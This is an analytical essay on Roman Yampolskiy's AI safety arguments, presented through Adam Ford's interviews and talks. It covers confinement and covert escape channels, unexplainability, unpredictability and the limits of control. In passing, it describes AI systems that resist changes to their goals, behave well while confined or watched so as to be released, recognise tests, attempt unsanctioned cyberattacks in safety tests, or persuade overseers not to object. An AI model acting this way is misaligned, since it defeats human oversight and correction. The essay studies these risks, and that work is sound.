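# Adam Ford's interviews with Roman Yampolskiy on AI safety engineering and uncontrollability

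## The interviews and the idea of AI safety engineering

Adam Ford is an Australian futurist who has filmed conversations with scientists and philosophers about the long-term future since the early 2010s. He publishes interviews and runs events under the name Science, Technology and the Future, or SciFuture. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky who argues that people could not keep control of a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Ford has interviewed him about AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, whether by accident or because someone intends it.

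Ford came to the subject from information technology. A speaker's biography in the Lifeboat Foundation's *How Superintelligent AI Will Likely Transform Our Future* (2022) describes him as a "grass roots journalist" with a master's degree in IT from RMIT in Melbourne, work experience as a data architect, analyst and engineer, and an affiliation with the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Ford once filmed in Oxford, wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Adam Ford Interview* that Ford already had 506 videos on YouTube, almost all of them with futurists. Ford also convenes Future Day on 1 March, which he hopes will give thinking about the future a fixed place in the calendar.

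The best-documented recording of Yampolskiy on Ford's platform is a talk rather than an interview. He gave it at Future Day in March 2026 under the title "AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable", which is also the title of one of his books. The video appeared on 1 March in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Roman Yampolskiy — AI* (2026), with a description. According to the description, Yampolskiy argued that nobody can fully audit the decisions of deep-learning systems, that nobody can forecast the actions of a smarter agent without running it, and that there is no proof that people could safely contain a superintelligent system or align it with their values. He ended by asking researchers to build specialised AI instead of general superintelligence.

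Interviews between Ford and Yampolskiy are harder to find. The interviews Ford (2023) shared on the Lifeboat blog between June 2020 and July 2023 are with other people, including the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach and the philosopher Leslie Allan. Yampolskiy has given long interviews to other hosts. He discussed machine ethics and robot rights in 2015 for Singularity Weblog's *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Superintelligence*, and the uses of cybersecurity for AI safety on a Future of Life Institute podcast. In September 2026, he told Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification (2026), that the world needs a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

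Much of how he argues comes from his training. He earned his doctorate at the University at Buffalo and founded the Cyber Security Lab at Louisville. The Foresight Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy* lists behavioural biometrics (telling people apart by how they act) and digital forensics first among his interests. In Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, he answered a question about philosophy by calling himself a computer scientist and an engineer, and said a computer scientist is a sort of applied philosopher who gets to find out whether his ideas work.

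### The terms and their author

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a limited range of tasks, such as sorting mail. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. A superintelligence would be much more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people want or value.

Yampolskiy developed his early position with Joshua Fox, then a research associate at the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, they expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short. Their reasoning follows the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities would therefore be better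 at designing machines, its successor would be better still, and so on. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Intelligence here means only the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Much of their argument depends on the fact that this definition doesn't require a machine to be conscious or kind.

Podcast hosts tend to introduce Yampolskiy as the man who coined the term "AI safety". The Lifeboat Foundation's *The AI Safety Expert* dates the coinage to 2010. The show notes to The Great Simplification's *Ep 233* date it to "fifteen years ago", which is 2011 counting back from September 2026, and in the episode Hagens calls him the "actual originator" of the whole field. Going by the written record, he seems to have coined only the longer phrase "AI safety engineering". He put "artificial intelligence safety engineering" in the title of a 2011 conference paper, and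 he and Fox announced "a new field which we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'". But on the same page they write that work in the area has already begun, cite papers from 1998 onwards, and credit the engineer Eric Drexler with a proposal of 1986. So by his own account he did not originate the field, and "AI safety" is such a plain phrase that it would be hard to prove who used it first.

### The case against machine ethics

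Yampolskiy's 2011 paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, is subtitled "Why machine ethics is a wrong approach". Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines moral principles or the capacity to make moral judgements. In the abstract, Yampolskiy calls attempts to let machines make ethical decisions or hold rights "misguided" and proposes a science of safety engineering instead. He and Fox later expanded the argument.

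Yampolskiy and Fox first complain that most papers in the literature do little more than argue over which human school of ethics to install, such as Kantian or utilitarian, and are nearly always about machines of human ability or less. This is a bit unfair to the better work. Behind the complaint is an argument about how to make a very capable machine behave well. You could forbid bad behaviour, reward good behaviour, hope that intelligence brings morality with it, or build in the right goals from the start. Yampolskiy and Fox try to rule out all but the last.

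They begin their case against rules with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, then require it to obey them, then to protect itself. They observe that Asimov wanted good plots and got them from laws that go wrong in every story, so the stories prove little about real machines either way. Their own objection is that no finite set of rules covers every situation, and that rules interact in ways the people who wrote them did not foresee. A system smarter than those people would be better able to find the gaps. People would also disagree about which rules to adopt, since moral norms differ between societies and often conflict within one person.

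In 2009, Robin Hanson proposed giving robots incentives to behave well. He argued that people should care less about what robots want than about whether robots keep the law. If machines trade with people, respect property, and use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, people could prosper alongside far more capable machines. Yampolskiy and Fox accept this argument for an early period when machines have roughly human abilities. They reject it for superintelligence, which could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people could sell it.

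This reply is weaker than it looks, because Yampolskiy and Fox assume without argument that "a single intelligence is far more powerful than the entire state". Hanson was describing many machines of comparable power, each with reason to fear the others, and a machine in that position might well want courts and contracts. The disagreement is therefore over whether power ends up in one system or in many. Even in Hanson's world, though, people would have only weak protection, because it would depend on the machines continuing to find it convenient to share a legal system with them.

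Yampolskiy and Fox deal best with the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be moral. They point to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, which will pursue any reward function it is given. Nothing in the model favours human welfare. They add that an agent has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because after the change it would no longer pursue its current ones. They illustrate this with an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he knows he would then kill, and he does not want that to happen. By the same reasoning, a machine with bad goals would resist being given good ones.

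So intelligence does not guarantee good values. Yampolskiy and Fox go further and argue that a superintelligence will probably lack them, because goals that favour people are a tiny part of the space of possible goals. But engineers do not draw goals from that space at random. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that a mind modelled on ours might resemble ours, and they divide future systems into those inspired by the brain and those engineered from scratch. A system trained on an enormous quantity of human writing fits neither group well. How closely its values would resemble human ones is an empirical question that counting possible minds cannot answer.

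Yampolskiy and Fox also have a separate objection to machine ethics. Some researchers had proposed a Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if its answers to moral questions match the answers people give. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that such a test measures the ability to predict, "not motivation to act on moral principles". A fraud can know what an honest person would say. If a machine's ability to deceive grows faster than people's ability to check, a display of good character does more harm than none, because people will become less careful because of it.

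Yampolskiy and Fox discuss robot rights more briefly. They hold that machines should be tools, and that designers should leave out the desire for freedom or status and the capacity to suffer, since these lead people to ascribe rights. They also worry that, because software is easy to copy, a state that gave each copy a vote would soon hand elections to whoever could make the most copies. Their advice about what to build is reasonable, but it is an incomplete answer to the question of rights because it does not say what people would owe to a machine that could suffer after all. Yampolskiy and Fox partly concede this elsewhere in the paper, where they say that an AGI modelled on human beings might feel pain and that many experiments on it would then be unethical.

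### What safety engineering asks for

With the other approaches ruled out, the machine's own goals must lead it to cooperate. It needs "safe and stable end-goals from the beginning" and must keep them while it rebuilds itself. For Yampolskiy and Fox, the new field's grand challenge is to build a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each generation would provide a proof that it and its next upgrade are safe, and outsiders could check that proof.

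Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledge that this was far off. Errors multiply as a system grows more complex, and a single error would void the guarantee. Löb's theorem poses another difficulty, because it shows that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine deciding whether to approve a successor that reasons as it does may therefore be unable to prove that the successor's proofs can be trusted. Yampolskiy and Fox do see one advantage, which is that if the first machine has the right goals, it will be a capable ally in preserving them.

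Their proposals for institutions were more practical. They compare AGI research with medical experiments, which review boards have overseen in American universities since the 1970s, and with the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for work with recombinant DNA. Boards of experts would read each AI research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI or might lead to AGI, in which case it could face anything from supervision to a complete ban. They give mail sorting and spellchecking as examples of plainly harmless research. The spellchecking example is less convincing now, because the general-purpose language models of the 2020s grew out of programs that predict the next word in a text, a task not far from spellchecking. A board sitting in 2012 would very likely have approved the early ones with little scrutiny.

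An outlook Yampolskiy brought from computer security makes all this count as engineering in his sense, and not just ethics under another name. A bridge builder has to plan for wind and heavy lorries, but a security engineer assumes that someone is looking for the weakest point. A long record of normal operation is therefore poor evidence of safety, since an opponent will choose the abnormal case. The engineer should consider the worst outcome an able opponent could cause, however rarely it would happen by chance.

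AI safety engineers face two kinds of opponent. The first is people who might hack a system, misuse it or deliberately build a malicious one. The second is the system itself, if its goals conflict with those of its operators. Yampolskiy had already worked on the first kind in a field he named artimetrics, which adapts biometrics to identify software agents, including those that disguise themselves. He and Fox suggest that researchers could develop these methods against today's malware and later use them against more capable systems.

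Yampolskiy also uses the comparison with security to show how AI failures could be worse. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) collected reported failures of AI systems and predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious. (The co-author, listed as M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) They rated failures of narrow AI as moderate, like ordinary security breaches, but treated failures of general AI as different in kind. A bank that loses money to a thief can repay its customers and fix the flaw, but Yampolskiy thinks there might be no chance to repair anything after a superintelligence fails. He told Hagens that developers would need a "perpetual safety machine", one that never fails however advanced the AI becomes.

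The demand for perfect safety depends largely on whether the first serious failure would also be the last. If it would, only a failure rate of zero is acceptable. If failures instead vary in severity, and small ones happen early enough to learn from, engineers may be able to find and fix flaws as they usually do, and perfection is more than people need. A security mindset involves planning for the worst case, but this doesn't establish how likely that case is.

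### A reply on behalf of machine ethics

Defenders of machine ethics can accept nearly every criticism above and still reject the conclusion. Yampolskiy and Fox want a machine whose primary goal is human welfare, "correctly defined", and somebody has to define it. They say that optimising one value and neglecting the rest would be disastrous, as when a machine told to maximise happiness wires everyone's brain to a current, and that the goal must include the whole range of human values at once. Deciding what belongs in that range, and what to do when those values conflict, is moral philosophy. A proof of safety shows that a system meets its specification, so if the specification is bad, a flawless proof would only make the bad outcome certain.

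Other writers at the time reached the same conclusion. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, took the danger from self-improving machines as seriously as Yampolskiy did and concluded that the world needed a machine ethics that could address it. They recommended looking at ideal preference theories, which hold that what is good for people is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* treated the safe operation of AI as one part of the ethics of AI, alongside questions about the moral status of machines, so on its account safety engineering and machine ethics do not compete.

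The reply seems right, and Yampolskiy and Fox nearly concede it. The 2011 abstract proposes safety engineering "instead", but the longer paper describes a need to "supplement philosophy with applied science". Their criticism holds against one style of machine ethics, in which a designer turns a chosen moral theory into constraints and adds them to a system whose goals came from elsewhere. It also leaves the ethicists with a practical problem, because even with a perfect account of human values, someone would have to give a machine those values and then check that it had them.

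### Confinement

Nobody knew how to do that in 2012. The usual proposal for handling a dangerous machine in the meantime was confinement, which means running an AI system in an environment that restricts its exchange with the outside world. Drexler had suggested in 1986 that people might confine machines of more than human ability and study their output safely. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the idea its best-known name in 2010, when he described a "leakproof singularity". By "singularity" he meant the arrival of AI at human level and above. Its builders would keep such systems inside simulated worlds and release them only after fully understanding how the systems tended to behave.

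*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy 2011, usually cited as 2012) turned Chalmers's suggestion into a problem in computer security. Yampolskiy and Fox restate the problem as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside "via legitimate or covert channels" unless a confinement authority has approved the exchange. Legitimate channels are the ones the builders put there on purpose. A covert channel is any other feature of the system that happens to carry information. Escape can then be defined exactly as any unapproved exchange of information with the outside, whether or not the AI has done any damage yet.

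The definition is demanding because it covers channels that nobody has thought of. It also explains why Yampolskiy never presented confinement as a lasting solution. A machine that exchanged nothing with anyone would be safe but useless. People build a superintelligence to get answers from it, so the authority has to approve some exchange, and the people who read the answers become part of the barrier. How well the barrier holds depends on how capable these guards are compared with the machine, whose ability is assumed to keep growing. His abstract accordingly describes an environment that "might delay" the harm while people benefit from the machine. He and Fox call every strategy of this kind a stopgap, useful until superhuman intelligence arrives.

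One objection is that Yampolskiy gives up on confinement too soon. A prisoner can't walk through a wall, however intelligent he is, and a barrier might rest on physical or mathematical limits that hold for any mind. Yampolskiy and Fox answer that complete physical isolation is impossible and that something smarter than its designers may notice what they missed. Confinement therefore can't be guaranteed, but good confinement could still delay an escape, perhaps for a long time.

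The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Chalmers wanted to use it to observe the machine. But a machine that can work out that people are watching, and that its release depends on what they see, has a reason to behave well while confined, whatever it intends to do after release. Observation is informative about systems too weak to reason this way, but becomes less informative as systems improve.

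In September 2026, Yampolskiy and Hagens discussed AI models that had attempted unsanctioned cyberattacks during safety tests, according to the show notes of The Great Simplification. Such an attack is evidence about confinement only if the model had to get past a working barrier to make it.

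## Whether people could explain or predict a superintelligence

Chalmers wanted people to release a confined system only after they fully understood how it tended to behave. Yampolskiy thinks they could never fully understand this. He gave his reasons in two short papers from 2019, one about explaining a superintelligence's decisions and one about predicting them.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. Read literally, these definitions are equivalent, since both mean that people cannot fully understand any fully accurate explanation of those decisions. He distinguishes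 the terms better in the abstract, where unexplainability means that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and incomprehensibility means that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which actions a system will take towards its objectives, even when they know its final goals. People can sometimes predict what they cannot explain. Hardly anyone can explain how they recognise faces, but anyone can predict that they will recognise their own mother. People can also explain a decision they failed to predict, as when a chess player is surprised that an engine gives up its queen but understands why once the engine shows that the sacrifice forces checkmate.

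### The dilemma about explanation

A large neural network bases each decision on many inputs and billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A complete explanation of a decision would be a copy of the network, and just as hard for a person to follow. An explanation that leaves some factors out is inaccurate, because those factors contributed to the decision. Yampolskiy concludes that beyond simple cases such as noughts and crosses, no explanation can be both accurate and understandable to people.

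He illustrates this with a mortgage lender that uses a neural network to approve or reject applicants based on a hundred facts about each one. A list of all hundred facts and the network's weights would be useless to an applicant, so the lender names only the two most important facts, such as income and debt. But the other 98 also contributed to the result, and a network that used only income and debt might have produced a different one.

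This argument is flawed because Yampolskiy uses "accurate" to mean both true and complete. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "If you owed $6,000 less, we would have approved the loan." The lender can check this by changing one number and running the network again. If the answer is now yes, the statement is exactly true, although it leaves out nearly everything the network did. It also tells the applicant what to change, which is what they wanted to know. A regulator who suspects the lender of treating women worse would need different evidence, perhaps from running thousands of applications twice with only the sex changed, but wouldn't need a complete account either.

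Yampolskiy answers that there is "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". Parents tell small children that a stork brings babies, and the children are satisfied without having learned anything. A superintelligence could likewise choose simplifications that persuade people without informing them. People used to accepting its answers would not notice when the answers became wrong or manipulative. After an accident, the cause might be a factor that the explanation left out.

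How useful a partial explanation is depends on the question. A claim about one loan application is easy to check. But a safety engineer usually wants to know that nothing in the network would ever lead it to do serious harm, and a summary that leaves out 98 out of 100 factors can't show that. A complete explanation of one decision couldn't show it either, since the next decision may depend on different parts of the network. So Yampolskiy is right that partial explanations are not enough to certify a superintelligence, but this is mostly because certification has to cover every case.

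He also offers a proof. One can write any decision, together with the data and the model behind it, as a string of binary digits. A useful explanation must be shorter than this string but lose nothing relevant, so explaining is a kind of lossless compression, like zipping a file. No lossless method can shorten every string, because there are too few shorter strings for each to get its own. For example, eight strings have exactly three binary digits, but only seven have fewer, counting the empty string. Some decisions therefore have no shorter explanation.

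The theorem is correct, and typical strings are even harder to shorten than Yampolskiy suggests, since fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. Yet zip programs work well on ordinary documents because these, unlike typical strings, are full of patterns. Training gives a network patterns too, so counting strings can't show how far a particular network can be simplified.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives Yampolskiy's argument weaker support. It shows that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements of arithmetic unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation, though he admits that the matching need not preserve meaning. The matching also confuses why a machine made a decision with whether the decision was right. There may be no proof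 that a decision was right, but the machine reaches it by a finite series of steps, and a record of those steps is an exact account of why it decided as it did, even if nobody can read it.

Designers could avoid the dilemma by building systems that make only decisions they can explain. Yampolskiy advises against this because such a system would not always make the best decision, which "may have safety consequences". This is an odd objection from a safety engineer, since engineers often give up performance for safety. A lender might sensibly prefer a slightly worse network with ten inputs.

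Yampolskiy bases his case for incomprehensibility mainly on the limits of the human mind. Short-term memory holds about seven items, while a machine might hold a trillion. Nobody has ever scored above 250 on an IQ test, so he expects any concept that requires a higher score to be beyond everyone. The point about memory proves little, because people write long arguments down, divide them into parts and share the parts among specialists. The point about IQ is worse, since an IQ score ranks a person against other people and doesn't measure how hard a concept is. Still, an explanation could in practice be too long for any team to get through in time to use it.

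### Predicting a smarter agent

The argument that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions is a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict every decision could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

A novice who could predict every move of a strong chess engine could play those moves himself and beat a grandmaster. Even the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know what it would do on each turn. Yampolskiy says they could predict only that it would try to win, and it did. A novice could predict that too. As an agent becomes more capable, people become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the final result. Researchers call this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

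The proof rules out only a complete forecast by an unaided person. A chess novice can predict many of an engine's individual moves, such as the recapture of a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the later journal version under a title that limits the claim to "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". A novice with an identical copy of the engine could predict even more, because he could run the copy on the same position and see the move.

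Safety may not require people to predict a superintelligence's moves. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always returns its list in order, without knowing which lists people will give it. Similarly, a novice playing a chess engine knows that it will never move a bishop like a knight, because the software rejects illegal moves. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" doesn't follow if people can set limits on the outcome and show that the limits hold.

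Such limits are much harder to set outside chess, because in chess the rules fix everything that can happen and everyone knows the goal. Even in chess, a novice who knows the engine will win can't tell whether he will keep his rooks, because the engine will take them only if that helps it win. With a superintelligence, people would care mostly about what happens to the things they value while it pursues its goal. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal and that most of them are unsafe, often because of side effects. In real tasks the goal may also be vague, as in "make the world better".

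The limits would also have to cover actions that nobody has thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, studied agents that can win by means people could not invent and would not understand even if they saw them in advance. Some limits would apply even to these agents, since no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. Bostrom thought that people might also predict much of what a superintelligence would do from the values they gave it, but those predictions can only be as good as their success at alignment. Rice's theorem restricts general methods of checking what programs will do, and is more important to Yampolskiy's argument about control.

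### Computational irreducibility

SciFuture's summary of the March 2026 talk also invokes computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that for some processes, the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to carry out the million steps. By contrast, an astronomer can work out where a planet will be in ten years without computing its position on every day in between, because the equations allow a shortcut. Wolfram found examples of such irreducible processes among cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change at each step according to a simple rule about their neighbours.

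If a superintelligence is irreducible in this sense, people can't know exactly what it will do without running it or doing an equal amount of work. This limit doesn't depend on the superintelligence being smarter than people. A cellular automaton has no intelligence, but if it is irreducible, even a superintelligence would have to work through its steps to predict exactly what it will do.

Irreducibility doesn't rule out rough predictions. Yampolskiy cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who built simplified automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of irreducible ones without tracking the small details. To use irreducibility as an argument against the safety of a particular system, one would have to show that there is no shortcut to predicting its dangerous behaviour, not just its small details. Irreducibility also doesn't prevent anyone from testing the system by running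 it, but the system will meet inputs in the outside world that the test didn't include, and even a test run of a superintelligence may be dangerous.

### Evidence from inside current models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, so their results bear on the dilemma about explanation. Their most ambitious aim was to break a network into understandable parts and describe completely how those parts produce its behaviour. Two leading teams have moved away from this aim. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described the change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at the AI company Anthropic, and reported that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

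The difficulty of fully explaining models that are not superintelligent supports Yampolskiy's claim about unexplainability, since these models ought to be easier to explain than a superintelligence. But it doesn't show that a full explanation is impossible, and both teams also changed course because they wanted results that would help with safety soon.

Some researchers think the field gave up too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable in 2023. In the newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main function and only 2–4% are not yet understood, counting the two directions of a neuron's activity separately. He calls this a working hypothesis. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders don't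 know whether the methods work on the laboratories' private architectures. If Cammarata is right, trained networks are far more orderly than typical strings, which weakens the argument from compression. But the dilemma would remain, because a list of what every neuron does is about as long as the network, and a decision depends on how the neurons combine.

Research on translating activations, the lists of numbers that encode parts of a model's internal state, into text shows how much a short account loses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models in pairs. One model turns an activation into a short text, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction,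 the pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8. The score covers single activations, not whole decisions. The texts also contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the text might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

Yampolskiy was therefore right that short accounts are inaccurate, but these are still useful. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which auditors had to find a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time without the texts and still only 12–15% of the time with them. A real auditor also wouldn't know whether there was a motive to find.

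Asking a model to explain itself has limits too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model can report only a privileged set of its internal representations, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing, so even an honest model might leave out most of what produced its decision. Yampolskiy had expected something like this finding from experiments on split-brain patients, who make up reasons for their actions afterwards.

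Anthropic reports that the translated texts contained signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations it examined. If models can tell tests from real use, tests are a poorer guide to how they will behave later.

On the other hand, the texts sometimes let people predict an action. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. When they rewrote the text to be about a mouse and adjusted the model's activity to match, the rhyme changed about half the time, which is evidence that the model was using the plan. Yampolskiy's proof assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it. But someone who reads a plan the model has already formed can predict the decision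 without being able to make it, provided the plan is one that people can read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that tools for translating internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

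## Whether people could control a superintelligence

Yampolskiy cares about explaining and predicting a machine's decisions mostly because he thinks people can't control a machine without doing both. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects dozens of definitions of the control problem and condenses them into the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Yampolskiy showed Kentucky legislators the same question in *Future with AI* (2023).

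Yampolskiy analyses only the worst case, a single superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could control anything weaker. That's true, but even if nobody could control such a machine, people might still control many weaker ones. He agrees that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy describes four kinds of control over an AI, such as a driverless car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from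 a workout.

As control moves from explicit to delegated, the passenger decides less and the car decides more. Yampolskiy thinks explicit control is dangerous because the machine obeys literally, and people give ambiguous, foolish and sometimes malicious orders. Under delegated control, the machine makes all the decisions and no human is in charge. In his view, implicit and aligned control mix these two problems without solving either, so humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". He sketches a graph in which a machine's autonomy rises and human control falls as the machine becomes more capable. He suggests that people could settle for a point in the middle, giving up some capability to keep some control. On the physicist Brian Keating's podcast *Into the Impossible*, he compared this tradeoff to raising a child. A baby stays where its parents put it but can do very little,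 while a teenager is more capable but harder to control.

The car example doesn't fit this trade very well. The passenger presumably wanted to stop without being hit by a lorry, so he loses nothing he wanted when the car stops on the hard shoulder. How freely a machine interprets an order is a separate matter from who has the final say. Yampolskiy writes that remaining in control means having the "final say in what the system does or doesn't do". The passenger outside the gym still has that if the car drives on when he tells it to.

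But having the final say helps people less when they don't understand what they are approving. The passenger knows what a gym is, whereas people overseeing a superintelligence might not know enough about its plans to object, or it might talk them out of objecting.

Yampolskiy also argues that a superintelligent adviser would be useless unless its values differed from ours. This is a mistake, since a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants is still useful because she knows more medicine. He has a better case against Yudkowsky's version of an ideal preference theory, in which an AI would do what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together". The AI would in effect be taking orders from people who don't exist, and after enough of this imagined growth, they might want things that people alive now would find repugnant.

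### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy says he can prove that no kind of control gives people both safety and control with complete certainty. His proof about explicit control uses a single order, "Disobey!" Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An AI under explicit control carries out every order to the letter.
2. Someone gives it the order "Disobey!"
3. If the AI obeys, it has obeyed when the order was to disobey, so it has violated the order.
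4. If the AI disobeys, it has also violated the order.
5. Either way it has violated an order, so it was not under explicit control.

Step 3 works only if the order refers to itself. Usually "disobey" refers to some other order. If a passenger says "Disobey my next order" and then "Turn left", the car can drive straight on. It disobeys the second order because the passenger told it to, so nobody would say he had lost control of the car.

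Yampolskiy means the self-referring version, which he compares to the sentence "This sentence is false". On that reading the argument is valid, but it shows only that no agent can obey every order that can be put into words. It doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence. A private can't obey "Disobey this order" either, but a sergeant can still command him. The paradox doesn't arise for an ordinary car, because it has no pedal that means "disobey". Designers could limit the commands a superintelligence accepts in a similar way, or have it respond to a contradictory order by asking for another one. This would fall short of complete control in Yampolskiy's sense, but it wouldn't leave anyone worse off.

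He treats "Disobey!" as one example of a type of contradictory order. People give conflicting instructions, such as to arrive by noon and never to speed, but they can resolve the conflict by saying which takes priority. The motorway example is a better argument against explicit control than the proof, because the order to stop makes sense but obeying it could kill the passenger.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

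According to the Lifeboat Foundation's description of the Future Day talk, Yampolskiy also used two computer science theorems to argue that some safety guarantees for AGI are mathematically impossible. Both theorems are about what people can find out about a program in advance.

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that adds up a column of figures finishes. Another program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It finishes only if such a number exists, a question the mathematician Christian Goldbach raised in 1742. The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that there is no such method.

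His proof also uses self-reference, but more convincingly. If someone had written a checker that was always right, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program and use the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. It would then run for ever if the answer was yes, and stop if the answer was no. When given its own text, the contrary program would do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about at least one program. Nobody can dismiss the contrary program as a badly worded order, because anyone who had the checker could write it in a few lines.

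People can't establish that an AI is safe just by watching it run. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy imagines people who run an AI for ten minutes and decide that it is friendly, but after eleven minutes it decides to kill them.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the word "attack". No method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem covers only behaviour, not features of a program's text such as its length, which anyone can check.

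To see how this applies to safety, take any program P. Suppose a second program runs P, sealed off so that P can't affect anything else, and deletes a hospital's records once P stops. If P never stops, the records are safe. So a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it would ever delete the records could also tell whether any given P stops. Turing proved that no checker can do that, so there is no universal safety checker. Yampolskiy reproduces a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that uses this construction, with harm to humans in place of the deleted records. He notes that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

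Now suppose the second program contains a counter that switches it off after 100 steps. Running it for 100 steps shows whether it will delete the records on a given input. If it reads one binary digit at a step, it can read no more than 100 digits, so the number of possible inputs is finite, at about 1 followed by 30 zeros. A practical checker would have to reason about inputs in large groups, but no theorem rules out such a checker.

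In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend building AI systems that are certain to stop after a finite number of steps. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) agrees with Yampolskiy. He replies that such a limit makes it possible in principle to check one fixed system, though perhaps not in practice, and that a system that rewrites itself will soon differ from the one people checked.

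### One program instead of all programs

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they leave open the possibility of proving that a particular program is safe, and engineers need only one such program. They can discard any design they can't prove safe, even if it is in fact safe, and try another. The theorems also allow for a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

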